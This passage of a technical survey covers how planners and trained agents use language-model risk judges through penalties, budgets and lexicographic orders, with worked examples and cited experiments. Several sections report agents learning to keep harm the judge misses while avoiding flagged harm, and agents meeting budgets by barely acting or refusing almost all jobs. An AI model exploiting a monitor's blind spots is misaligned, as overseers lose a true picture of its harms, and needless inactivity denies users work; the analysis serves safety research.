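If the judge mistakenly gives live migrations a risk of zero, Plan A is worth 10 at every λ. Raising λ then widens Plan A's lead over the next-best plan, from 2.8 points at λ = 80 to 7 at λ = 800, because the planner still subtracts a penalty for B's visible risk.

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained chatbots using a commercial model, Jev, as the judge of harm. Before training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers and confidently flagged no harmless ones. For harmful requests, the chatbot's reward was 1 minus Jev's probability of harm. In the main run, with Llama-3.1-8B, answers that Jev confidently passed but a reference judge classified as harmful fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. But across most runs, such answers made up a growing share of the remaining harm.

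The penalty therefore reduced even some harm that the judge failed to detect, perhaps because learning to refuse one kind of request carries over to similar ones. Rounding the same judge's probability to 0 or 1 instead increased the harm that the judge confidently passed, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. With rounding, 92% of the groups of answers to harmful prompts had identical rewards and gave the chatbot nothing to learn from, compared with 70–75% without rounding.

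The estimated levels of hidden harm are probably too high, since human annotators agreed with only 13.3% of a broader set of suspected misses. But a stronger judge may not remove the blind spot, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of ten misses that the annotators confirmed.

### Training can cancel a larger penalty

A larger penalty weight does not always have a larger effect on learning. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language-model agents, runs a group of attempts at the same task. It scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight attempts earn the same reward and one causes harm, the harmful attempt scores −2.65 and each of the others 0.38, whether the penalty is 10 or 80. The penalty has no effect in groups where no attempt causes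 harm.

*TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,295 harmless requests to agents that use software tools. In about one episode in eight, a hidden hazard made it dangerous to act without checking first. The table gives the percentage of hazardous episodes that ended in harm.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6 | 84.8 | 78.9 |
| GRPO | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
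| GRPO, penalties 4 times larger | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.3 |
| GRPO, penalties 8 times larger | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.9 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 81.6 | 56.9 |

TAP, an alternative, gives the worst attempts in each group exponentially more influence. Its agents still completed at least 94% of the tasks in hazard-free episodes. Refusing a task also earned a low reward, so an agent could not avoid the penalty by doing less.

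Dong and colleagues also object to averaging itself. An ordinary penalty treats a 5% chance of losing 40 points as equal to a certain loss of 2, although many people would pay more than 2 to avoid the gamble. They therefore maximise

(1/β) ln E[exp(βr)],

where r is the reward after any penalty and a negative β expresses aversion to risk. For the database at λ = 40, the average favours A (8.0) over B (7.6). With β = −0.1, A is worth −3.0, B 3.7 and C 3, so the planner picks B.

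A planner that uses unstandardised rewards could make the same choice with λ above 50. Larger penalties therefore failed in these experiments mainly because of the standardisation, and the argument for risk aversion has to be based on what users want.

Penalties have worked well in training when the signal was exact. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) subtracted a penalty whenever a check of the agent's executed actions found a broken rule. Its agent completed tasks safely under restricted permissions in 91.7% of attempts, compared with 72.9% for the original model and 25.0% for a model trained only on the task. The trained agent also knew the rules it had to follow, whereas the agents in TAP's tests had to look for the hazard.

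### Why designers still use penalties

With a penalty, a small error in the language model's risk judgement changes a plan's value slightly, and changes which plan the agent chooses only when two plans are nearly tied. Every action also stays available, so a false alarm can't leave the agent with no action to take.

A planner can also use penalties to weigh one risk against another. Suppose the old database has a security hole, and the delay in Plan C leaves a 0.08 chance that an attacker destroys the records. At λ = 80, Plan C falls to −3.4 and the planner migrates with Plan B. This works only if the judge rates both the risk of waiting and the risk of acting. But because penalties allow such trade-offs, a large enough reward can outweigh any harm. A plan with a reward of 100 and a 50% chance of losing the records would be worth 60 and would score higher than all three plans.

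Robot navigation suits this approach, since there is usually a slightly longer path with slightly less risk. In *Bootstrapped LLM Semantics for Context-Aware Path Planning*, Amani, Behesthi and Akhavian (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini for 16 danger ratings for each kind of obstacle on a simulated construction site. They dropped the lowest ratings and averaged the rest, which reduces random error and makes the estimate more cautious. The planner then minimised distance plus a penalty for passing close to dangerous objects.

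The shortest path was 65.3 units long and came within 0.5 units of an obstacle. When the prompt described the site as very busy, the robot took a path of 88.1 units and stayed at least 7.5 units from any obstacle. When the prompt described the site as very empty, the path was 71.0 units long. In another layout, the robot was told that the plumbers had gone home, and its path was the same length as the shortest one. The judge still gave the pipe store a danger of 0.24, but the penalty was too small to justify a detour.

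*Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (Lee, Guo and Kavraki, 2026) builds a semantic risk field, which assigns a risk to every point around a robot according to what the robot is carrying. For a cup of water and a laptop, a language model supplies a weight for each of six directions and a distance over which the danger fades. The position above the laptop gets a high weight because water falls. A shelf between the cup and the laptop lowers the risk because the method measures distance around obstacles. The planner minimises the ordinary cost of the motion plus 1,000 times the risk accumulated along the path.

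They compared this planner with one that only avoids collisions, and scored both on risk maps drawn up by people, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Scene | Average risk, collisions only | Average risk, with penalty | Path length, collisions only | Path length, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine glass among fragile objects | 0.654 | 0.014 | 0.96 m | 1.86 m |
| Water near a laptop | 0.580 | 0.408 | 0.68 m | 0.91 m |
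| Banana near a hot stove | 0.275 | 0.014 | 1.45 m | 1.75 m |

The penalty reduced exposure in every scene, but the path near the laptop still reached a maximum risk of 0.691. These scenes used hand-assigned object labels and risk weights, so they test how the planner uses good risk judgements. In a separate check, three language models agreed with human raters in 27 to 29 of 30 cases on whether a pair of objects was risky.

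That check did not cover the size of the weights, which matters a great deal near the top of the scale. Lee, Guo and Kavraki convert weights to costs with a steep curve so that the planner treats some places as almost forbidden. A weight of 0.9 becomes a cost of 45 and a weight of 0.99 a cost of about 134,000, before the planner rescales the field. A small error in a weight in this range can turn a mild preference into a near-prohibition. They forbid collisions outright rather than relying on the penalty.

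## Limiting expected harm with a budget

A designer may know how often losing a database would be tolerable, but not how many points of reward to deduct for each loss. A constrained Markov decision process uses that tolerable frequency as its budget d, and its solution is the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost C(π) is at most d.

Suppose the company accepts a 2% probability of serious harm per migration, so d = 0.02. Plan A exceeds this budget, and Plan B uses half of it. The planner can stay within the budget and raise its expected reward above B's 8 points by choosing between the plans at random. If it picks A with probability q and B otherwise, the probability of serious harm is 0.05q + 0.01(1 − q), which equals 0.02 at q = 0.25. The expected reward is then 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 8 = 8.5.

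### Adjusting the multiplier

Many methods look for this solution through the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d),

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. For any given λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises L is also the best policy under a penalty weight of λ. The difference is that the algorithm keeps changing λ. With a limit on cost, the procedure that Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) analyse in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* has three steps:

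1. Run the best policy for the current λ for a fixed period, called an epoch.
2. Measure its average cost, Ĉ.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)), where η is a step size.

The multiplier rises when the measured cost is over budget and falls when it is under. The floor of zero prevents the planner from earning a bonus for harm. Here is the procedure for the database, starting at λ = 45 with η = 1,000:

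| Epoch | λ | Best plan | Cost minus budget | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | A | +0.03 | +30 |
| 2 | 75 | B | −0.01 | −10 |
| 3 | 65 | B | −0.01 | −10 |
| 4 | 55 | B | −0.01 | −10 |
| 5 | 45 | A | +0.03 | +30 |

The planner uses A in one epoch out of four, which gives an average risk of 0.02 and an average reward of 8.5. The multiplier moves back and forth across 50, the weight at which A and B tie. This weight is also the reward gained per unit of extra risk allowed, so raising the budget by 0.01 would add 0.5 points. A company that considers losing a database far worse than losing 50 points has therefore set its budget too high.

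The table uses exact values for expected harm. A real system has to measure it, and at a 5% risk it would lose about five databases in 100 live migrations to find out that it was over budget. A judge can estimate the expected harm of each migration before anything goes wrong, which is a strong reason to use one here.

### Why no fixed weight gives the mixture

At a penalty weight of λ = 50, plans A and B are both worth 7.5 points after the penalty, as is every random mixture of them, including one that picks A 90% of the time. The planner always picks A at lower weights and never at higher ones, so no fixed weight makes it prefer the mixture that meets the budget exactly.

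Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show the same thing with an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in a third. If the weights on the two required regions are both below 1, the agent neglects them. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region permanently. If both are exactly 1, every policy is equally good. This happens because an ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy without randomness, while a constrained one may need randomness to use its whole budget.

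Their guarantee therefore covers the sequence of policies produced as λ keeps changing. Over a long enough run, the average cost meets the limit with probability 1, and the average reward comes close to the best possible, with a smaller gap for smaller step sizes. This requires that some policy stays strictly within the limit and that the measured cost is correct on average. A developer who stops the process and keeps the latest policy loses the guarantee. In the database example, stopping in epoch 1 would leave Plan A in use, at two and a half times the budget. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead train a policy that takes λ as an input, and continue to update λ while the agent works.

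A policy that learns gradually responds late to changes in the penalty multiplier. In one experiment, the multiplier passed the value at which the policy should have changed about 8,000 training rounds before the policy did, and kept growing during the delay. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a second penalty, proportional to the square of the violation, which reduces the overshoot and oscillation because it acts immediately.

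### What an average limit permits

Under the mixture, the agent migrates one database in four live, with a 5% risk of losing each one. The budget holds only on average over all the migrations, so it does not protect the customers whose databases are migrated live. A designer who objects to any live migration has to limit each action separately or rule out random choices, which would leave only Plan B here.

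Frequent small harms and rare large ones can also have the same average cost. In *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025) object that a limit on average cost gives no protection against unlikely but severe losses. They instead limit the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over a chosen percentage of outcomes, starting from the worst. For example, an 80% chance of an outage with a severity of 0.01 has an expected cost of 0.008, which is close to the 0.01 for Plan B's 1% chance of a loss with a severity of 1. Over the worst 5% of outcomes, however, the average cost is 0.01 for the outage and 0.2 for Plan B.

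This stricter limit needs far more data. According to their theorem, a planner that limits the average harm in the worst 5% of outcomes would have to visit every decision point in its search about 590,000 times to be 95% sure of going no more than 0.1 over the limit. That is infeasible if each visit requires a new verdict from a language model.

### Budgets in tree search

Monte Carlo tree search simulates many possible futures from the current state and builds a tree of the actions and outcomes it has tried. Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024), in *Threshold UCT*, add a budget to this search without using a multiplier. At each point in the tree, their planner stores a curve that gives the highest reward it can reach at each level of expected cost. For the database, the corners of the curve are C (cost 0, reward 3), B (0.01, 8) and A (0.05, 10). The planner takes the corners just below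 and just above the budget and picks the riskier one with probability

(d − c_low) / (c_high − c_low) = (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.25.

The planner then has to update the budget as the plan unfolds. The remaining budget becomes 0.05 if the random draw selects A and 0.01 if it selects B. If the planner kept a budget of 0.02 after drawing B, it could take another 0.01 of risk later, which would bring the overall expected cost to 0.0275. Risk also counts against the budget when the outcome is good. For example, a coin toss with a cost of 1 point if lost uses up 0.5 of the budget even when the planner wins. If no action fits the remaining budget, the planner takes the one with the lowest expected cost.

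Kurečka and colleagues compared their planner, Threshold UCT, with two others on mazes with traps and in a simulated Manhattan, where a vehicle earned rewards for maintenance jobs and each job it accepted but finished late counted against the budget. The planner that adjusted a multiplier met the budget in Manhattan more often than Threshold UCT did, but it did so by refusing almost all the jobs, and it earned as little as a tenth as much reward. Its multiplier converged too slowly, so the search spent its limited simulations on overly cautious policies. The other planner searched for reward first and applied the budget afterwards. On large maps with a budget above zero, it met the budget in at most half of the cases.

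In Manhattan, Threshold UCT's average cost was within budget in about 74% of cases, and a statistical test ruled out an excess of more than 0.05 in every case. Across the tasks, it ran about 270 to 1,040 simulations per decision and took costs directly from the simulator. If a language model supplied the costs instead, it would have to assess many of these simulated steps, and its errors would go into the stored curves.

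### Costs taken from ordinary language

Researchers derived costs from language before they used today's language models as judges. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) collected more than 3,000 written rules for simulated worlds. One rule allowed the agent to walk on lava up to five times because it had special shoes. They trained one network to mark the forbidden squares and another to predict how many visits the text allowed, so both the cost and the budget came from the sentence. The system could therefore recognise every lava square and still set the wrong budget if it misread "up to 5 times".

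Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, removed the need for a hand-written cost function. One language model shortens the rule, and a second turns both the rule and a description of the current situation into lists of numbers. If the similarity between the two lists exceeds a threshold, the cost is 1, and otherwise it is 0. A learner then uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep the total cost within a budget. A higher threshold flags fewer situations, so the same budget can permit very different amounts of harm. The similarity score also measures how well a situation matches the rule, which may be only weakly related to how much damage the situation would cause.

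### What the judge's errors do to the budget

If a judge multiplies every risk by k, a policy that meets the budget d on judged cost has a true expected cost of up to d/k. The errors introduced earlier give these results for a budget of 0.02:

| Judge | Planner's choice | Judged cost | True cost | Reward | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | A 25%, B 75% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 8.5 | 50 |
| Risks halved | A 75%, B 25% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 9.5 | 100 |
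| Risks ten times too low | A | 0.005 | 0.05 | 10 | 0 |
| Risks ten times too high | B 20%, C 80% | 0.02 | 0.002 | 4 | 50 |
| Blind spot for live migrations | A | 0 | 0.05 | 10 | 0 |

Every row meets the budget according to the judge. When the judge halves the risks, the multiplier doubles to 100, but the judged cost falls only to 0.02, so the true cost is 0.04. A designer who knows the scale error can correct it by setting the budget to kd, here 0.01. With the blind spot, the multiplier stays at zero because the judge reports no risk that would raise it.

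Random error does less damage if the update averages many fresh verdicts instead of reusing a single stored one. If the planner stored the random verdicts used earlier, 0.02 for A and 0.04 for B, it would choose A every time and calculate that its expected harm was exactly on budget.

### Random error in predicted costs

Averaging also fails when a learner repeatedly picks the lowest of several noisy estimates. Many learners use a cost critic, a network that predicts each action's total future cost. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 0.02, and the critic independently estimates each at 0.01 or 0.03 with equal probability. The lower estimate is 0.01 in three cases out of four, so it averages 0.015, a quarter below the true cost.

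*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports this bias in two standard methods. The critics' predictions were consistently lower than the average cost of 1,000 actual episodes. Because each prediction builds on predictions for later states, the error spreads, and dangerous actions with high rewards start to appear within the budget.

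One remedy stores unsafe states that the agent has visited and adds a cost to new states that resemble them. It reduces this extra cost when the critic's estimates become too high. The method broke the budget less often than the alternatives in simulated navigation and running tasks. Adding a constant to every cost estimate worked worse, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. But in these experiments the environment supplied exact costs. If a judge supplied the costs and consistently missed some unsafe states, the method would never store those states.

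Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe But Not Sorry* that a critic that overstates costs everywhere makes safe and dangerous actions look similar, so the policy gets little information about how to adjust. In one navigation task, the error in the slope of the predicted costs was 0.58 for a standard critic and 1.95 for a deliberately cautious one. It was 0.10 for their own critic, which adds caution mainly where it is uncertain and the predicted cost is above average.

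The effect on behaviour was smaller. In a task where a simulated car had to press buttons and avoid hazards, the results were:

| Cost critic | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.20 | 9.50 |
| Standard | 5.12 | 5.96 |
| Cautious everywhere | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Cautious where uncertain | 6.38 | 6.01 |

Bethell and colleagues report that their critic cut cost by nearly 40% relative to an agent with no cost critic. Compared with the other two critics, it improved reward in this task, but the differences in cost were well within the variation between episodes.

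### From flags to harmful actions

If the judge answers only yes or no, the natural budget is a limit on the number of flags. As with the samples marked unsafe earlier, these flags include both false alarms and caught harms, so

expected flags = false alarm rate × harmless actions + (1 − miss rate) × harmful actions.

This holds even if the judge's errors are related to each other, because expected values always add up.

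False alarms alone can exceed a budget. Anthropic reports a false alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17% for Claude Code's judge. At those rates, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions and no harmful ones collects 0.8 flags on average. A policy that needs 200 actions therefore can't meet a budget of 0.5 flags per run, however safe the policy is. The update then raises the multiplier by at least 0.3η on average after every epoch, until the reward hardly matters. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this runaway growth in states from which no policy can satisfy the limit, and proposes a large upper bound on the multiplier. With such a bound, the budget becomes a fixed penalty at the maximum weight.

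The agent can also meet the budget by taking fewer actions. Even if every action is harmless, a run of more than 125 actions exceeds the budget of 0.5 expected flags, so a limit meant to reduce harm also restricts the length of the task.

A designer who knows both error rates can correct the budget. To allow an average of 0.5 harmful actions alongside 200 harmless ones, the limit on flags should be 0.004 × 200 + 0.83 × 0.5, or about 1.2. The same formula also works in reverse, to estimate how often harm really occurs:

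true harmful rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (1 − false alarm rate − miss rate).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to a paper from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that the estimate is right on average if the two error rates are known exactly. In practice, people have to estimate these rates from labelled examples.

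### When the correction breaks down

When harms are rare, the designer needs a very precise estimate of the false alarm rate. A rate of 0.4% measured on 10,000 actions has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.54%. Over 200 harmless actions, that means about 0.6 to 1.1 expected false flags, a range as wide as the 0.5 harmful actions the designer wants to allow. The miss rate is much less certain, since it comes from only 52 cases and could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. But this uncertainty changes the expected number of flags by only about 0.1, because there are few harmful actions to miss.

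A weak judge makes the correction unstable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the denominator approaches zero as the judge gets worse at telling the two kinds of case apart, so small errors in the flag rate become large errors in the estimate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in customer transactions handled by AI agents. If that judge raised no false alarms, a flag rate of 10% would give an estimated failure rate of about 50%. The judge flagged nothing in the study's main batch, so the formula had nothing to correct.

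When the flag rate falls below the assumed false alarm rate, the formula returns a negative number of harmful actions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to count similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, sets such estimates to zero. It also states that the correction assumes constant error rates across all cases, which is the assumption that matters most for a planner.

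Training under a budget tends to violate the assumption that the judge's miss rate stays constant. Suppose an agent's first 1,000 runs contain 100 harmful actions, 83 of a kind that the judge always catches and 17 of a kind that it always misses, so the miss rate is 17%. As the multiplier rises, the agent learns to avoid the first kind, while the second goes unpenalised. The miss rate among the remaining harmful actions is then 100%, and all the remaining flags are false alarms. A designer who still assumes a miss rate of 17% would estimate that no harm remains. To keep the correction valid, the designer needs new labelled examples from the current policy, including actions that the judge has passed.

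Errors that overestimate harm preserve the budget. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) learn a cost function from an evaluator who marks stretches of behaviour as safe or unsafe. A stretch counts as unsafe if it contains even one unsafe moment, so harmless moments near a dangerous one may also get a cost of 1. They prove that, with enough feedback, the learned cost is never below the true cost on average, so any policy that keeps the learned cost within budget also keeps the true cost within budget. The proof assumes that the evaluator never misses an unsafe moment. A language-model judge with a 17% miss rate doesn't meet that assumption, and its false alarms make up for its misses only if they fall on the same behaviour.

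### A vision-language signal in the multiplier

In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested whether a judge that looks at images could help a simulated car keep within a collision budget. The simulator records a cost only when a collision happens, so they hoped the judge would give earlier warning. They used CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a description. They gave it four descriptions of good driving and four of danger, such as a car about to crash into another vehicle.

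The two scores had different uses. The score for good driving added a small bonus to the reward at each step. The danger score, averaged over each training epoch, went into the multiplier update, which raised or lowered λ according to

(Ĉ − d) + w(v − τ),

where Ĉ is the measured collision cost, d = 25 is the budget, v is the average danger score, τ = 0.5 is a reference level and w = 0.01 is a weight. The multiplier stops changing when this sum is zero, which happens at

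Ĉ = d + w(τ − v).

Tetteh and Fleming studied the update in detail on a race track, where v was 0.624. The danger score therefore lowered the effective budget from 25 to 24.9988. When they replayed 189 training runs without the danger term, the multiplier never differed from its original value by more than 0.00036.

A larger weight would have lowered the effective budget without providing a warning. With w = 100 and the same average score, the effective budget would be 12.6, which the designer could set directly without a judge. Averaging over an epoch removes the information about when the danger appeared, so even a perfect detector would give no advance warning this way. To affect particular decisions, the judge's verdict has to be included in the cost of the step it refers to.

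The agents trained with CLIP still behaved differently from those trained without it. The table gives the share of test episodes that ended in a catastrophe, which Tetteh and Fleming define as a total cost of more than four times the budget. The first three settings are driving tasks with progressively denser traffic and larger maps. In the fourth, a car has to reach a goal among obstacles.

| Setting | Training runs per method | Without CLIP | With CLIP | 95% interval for the change, in percentage points |
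|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Obstacles | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

Since the multiplier hardly moved, these changes probably come from the reward bonus. The improvement on Hard appeared in nine of ten matched pairs of runs, and two other sets of descriptions also produced lower catastrophe rates there. The size of the improvement is uncertain because two sets of runs with the same settings differed by 8.2 percentage points. Some of it may also come from cars that did less. With CLIP, 28.6% of the episodes on Hard had no collision cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% without it.

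On Easy, all three sets of descriptions gave higher catastrophe rates than the standard method. The cause is unknown, and the evidence is weak because each method had only three training runs.

Tetteh and Fleming also tested whether CLIP's scores could give early warning on the race track by distinguishing moments 1 to 40 steps before a collision from other moments without contact. The AUROC was between 0.149 and 0.497 in every test, so the danger score was on average slightly lower before a crash than at other times. The confidence measure they derived from the scores did better at recognising a collision already under way, with an AUROC of 0.78 on the same track.

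The race track also shows how a budget on total cost can favour inactivity. In 1,000 test episodes, no car completed even the first of the seven stages. Across the training methods, average cost rose almost in proportion to the distance driven, with a correlation of 0.98. The methods with the lowest costs were mostly those whose cars had barely moved.

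## Putting safety first in a lexicographic order

Unlike a budget, a lexicographic order needs no limit fixed in advance. It ranks policies as a dictionary ranks words, where the second letter matters only between words with the same first letter. Policy π ranks above policy π′ if

C(π) < C(π′), or C(π) = C(π′) and R(π) > R(π′).

The planner picks C because it has the lowest risk of the three database plans, and it would still pick C if Plan B earned a million points.

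With a slack of σ, the planner picks the policy with the highest reward among those whose cost is within σ of C_min, the lowest attainable cost. At σ = 0.01, plans B and C both qualify, and the planner picks B.

Once the planner knows C_min, this is the same as a budget of C_min + σ. But a fixed budget and a fixed slack can give different results when the available plans change. If nobody is free to run the migration, Plan C is unavailable. A budget of zero then has no solution, while the order without slack selects Plan B. A budget of 0.01 still gives Plan B, but a slack of 0.01 now allows a total risk of 0.02, so the planner returns to the mixture that runs Plan A a quarter of the time. The order always gives an answer, but it doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety.

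Comparing plans two at a time with slack can produce circular preferences. Suppose the slack is 0.04. Plans A and B tie on safety, so A is preferred for its higher reward. B and C also tie on safety, and B is preferred for its higher reward. But C is safer than A by 0.05, so C is preferred to A. Measuring the slack from the safest available plan avoids this cycle. However, removing a plan the planner wouldn't have chosen can still change its choice, at least if it can't mix plans at random. Here it picks B when all three plans are available, but A when C is removed.

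### Why a very large penalty is not quite the same

For a fixed, finite list of plans, a large enough penalty weight selects the same plan as the lexicographic order without slack. The weight must exceed the highest ratio of extra reward to extra risk among the other plans, both measured relative to the safest plan. Here that ratio is 500, the weight at which B and C tie. Adding a plan with a reward of 8 and a risk of 0.0001 would raise the threshold to 50,000.

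When risk varies continuously, no finite penalty weight may be large enough to eliminate it. Suppose a robot gains √p points by cutting a corner at a risk of p. With a penalty weight of λ, its score is highest at a risk of 1/(4λ²), which is 0.0025 at λ = 10 and 0.000025 at λ = 100, but never zero. The finite-penalty theorem of Massiani and colleagues doesn't apply here because it assumes a positive minimum penalty for every unsafe policy. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, draw the same contrast with a path past an unsafe region. The penalty gives a shorter path that crosses part of the region, while the lexicographic order and a risk budget of zero both give the path around it.

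An infinite weight doesn't work either. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines a doctor with three cures for a fatal disease. The cures trigger a deadly reaction with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. If death has infinite disutility, all three have an expected value of minus infinity, and the doctor has no reason to prefer the third. With a lexicographic order, the doctor compares the probabilities themselves and picks the third cure.

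### Learning a safe policy first and a useful one second

Skalse and colleagues developed two families of learning algorithms for such orders. The first extends Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from each action in each state. Their version keeps one estimate for safety and another for the task. In each state, the learner

1. keeps the actions whose safety estimate is within a tolerance τ of the best,
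2. keeps those among them whose task estimate is within τ of the best, and
3. picks one of the remaining actions at random.

When the learner updates its task estimates, it also assumes that later choices will pass the safety step. Otherwise it would value a state for rewards it could collect only by acting unsafely.

They prove that this learner converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if the states and actions are finite, the rewards are bounded, and the learner keeps trying every action in every state. The tolerance τ must also be smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' values, which the designer usually can't know in advance. For larger tolerances, they prove that the final policy falls short of the best possible safety by at most τ/(1 − γ). The tolerance applies to each decision, so the shortfall can build up. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, it could reach 1,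 which is equivalent to certain harm.

The second family adjusts a policy directly. It improves safety quickly and the task reward more slowly, while keeping safety within τ of the level already reached. A Lagrange multiplier enforces this condition, so the method in effect applies a safety budget derived during training. Neither family guarantees safe behaviour during learning.

Skalse and colleagues compared one Q-learning version and two policy versions of their method with three other methods that need a limit on cost. They ran each method ten times per task and reported the results as learning curves, which support a ranking of the methods.

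| Task | Cost limit given to the rivals | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a pole upright on a cart without leaving a safe region | 10 | All three lexicographic methods and two rivals were quite safe. | Among these, lexicographic Q-learning earned the most and the two policy versions the least. |
| Cross a grid with unsafe squares, with a 10% chance of a random move at each step | 5 | Lexicographic Q-learning was safest. The policy versions matched two rivals. | Lexicographic Q-learning earned nothing. The policy versions earned the most. |
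| Drive through a busy junction | 1 | Every method had about as many collisions as a random driver. | One policy version and one rival earned the most. |

On the grid, the Q-learning agent mostly stayed near its starting square. Random moves make every trip slightly risky, so a strict lexicographic order may require this behaviour. On the cart task, an agent could earn high reward without leaving the safe region, but the Q-learning agent still left it at times.

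Skalse and colleagues describe the junction result as a graceful failure, because the learners turned to the second objective when the first proved too hard. That description seems generous for a safety method, since a car that couldn't learn to avoid collisions still learned to cross the junction.

Varying the slack from 0 to 1 on the cart task had a fairly gradual effect. A designer can also reverse the order. *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, 2022) puts task reward first and resistance to sensor noise second, and uses the tolerance to set how much reward the agent can give up for robustness.

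### The assumption that the order gives up

Decision theorists usually justify maximising a single number by appealing to four axioms about preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when they amount to maximising the expected value of one utility number.

| Axiom | Requirement |
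|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other. |
| Transitivity | If p is at least as good as q, and q as r, then p is at least as good as r. |
| Independence | Mixing p and q with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which is better. |
| Continuity | If p is at least as good as q, and q as r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q. |

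A lexicographic order violates Continuity. With a penalty weight of 80, a reward of 10 with an 8.75% risk of losing the records is as good as a safe reward of 3. Under the lexicographic order, no level of risk makes the two options equally good, because the reward of 10 is better at zero risk and worse at any risk above zero.

In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved that preferences satisfying the other three axioms still maximise expected utility, but that the utility may be a list of numbers compared lexicographically. His theorem leaves the length of the list open. Shakerinava and colleagues reduce it to two with an axiom they call Safety First. For an unsafe outcome o†, any safe lotteries p and q, and any ε > 0,

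ε o† + (1 − ε) p is worse than q.

Continuity still holds among safe lotteries. A safe outcome then has utility (0, u), and the unsafe outcome has utility (−1, 0). If losing the records also cancels the reward, the expected utilities are (−0.05, 9.5) for Plan A, (−0.01, 7.92) for Plan B and (0, 3) for Plan C. Plan C ranks first because its first component is the highest.

Another axiom, Memorylessness, extends this to sequences of actions by requiring that past events not affect preferences about the future. If the future after the current step is worth (u₁, u₂), a step with reward r makes the whole sequence worth

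(u₁, (1 + u₁) r + γ u₂).

The factor 1 + u₁ is the probability that the future stays safe, so a reward collected now counts only in that proportion.

Budgets violate Independence as well as Continuity. With a budget of 0.02, B is acceptable and A is not. But suppose the planner must run Plan C 60% of the time and can choose between A and B for the rest. Choosing A gives a risk of exactly 0.02 and a reward of 5.8, while choosing B gives a reward of only 5, so A is now preferred. Lexicographic preferences satisfy Independence, which lets Shakerinava and colleagues prove that some policy without randomness is optimal from every starting state, provided that the problem is finite and later outcomes are discounted. Under a budget, the best policy may need randomness and may depend on the starting state. The proof applies to the strict order, and allowing slack brings back the need for randomness.

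Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a lexicographic order suits only objectives that people would never trade against each other, and that such cases may be uncommon.

### What the judge's errors do to the order

The table shows which plan the planner picks under the errors introduced earlier, leaving out random mixtures.

| Judge | No slack | Slack of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | C | B |
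| Risks ten times too high | C | C |
| Risks ten times too low | C | A |
| Random error, one possible set of verdicts | C | C |
| Blind spot for live migrations | A | A |

A scale error doesn't change which plan is chosen when there is no slack, because multiplying every risk by the same number keeps their order. This is an advantage over penalties and budgets, and a judge that can only compare plans may be good enough. If the designer allows slack, it would have to be multiplied by the same factor to keep the error from affecting the choice.

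A judge that ranks individual steps correctly can still rank plans with several steps wrongly. Suppose one plan has a single step with a risk of 0.05 and another has two steps with a risk of 0.02 each. If the judge reports these step risks as 0.5 and 0.3, the steps are in the right order, but the plans' totals become 0.5 and 0.6, so the more dangerous plan looks safer.

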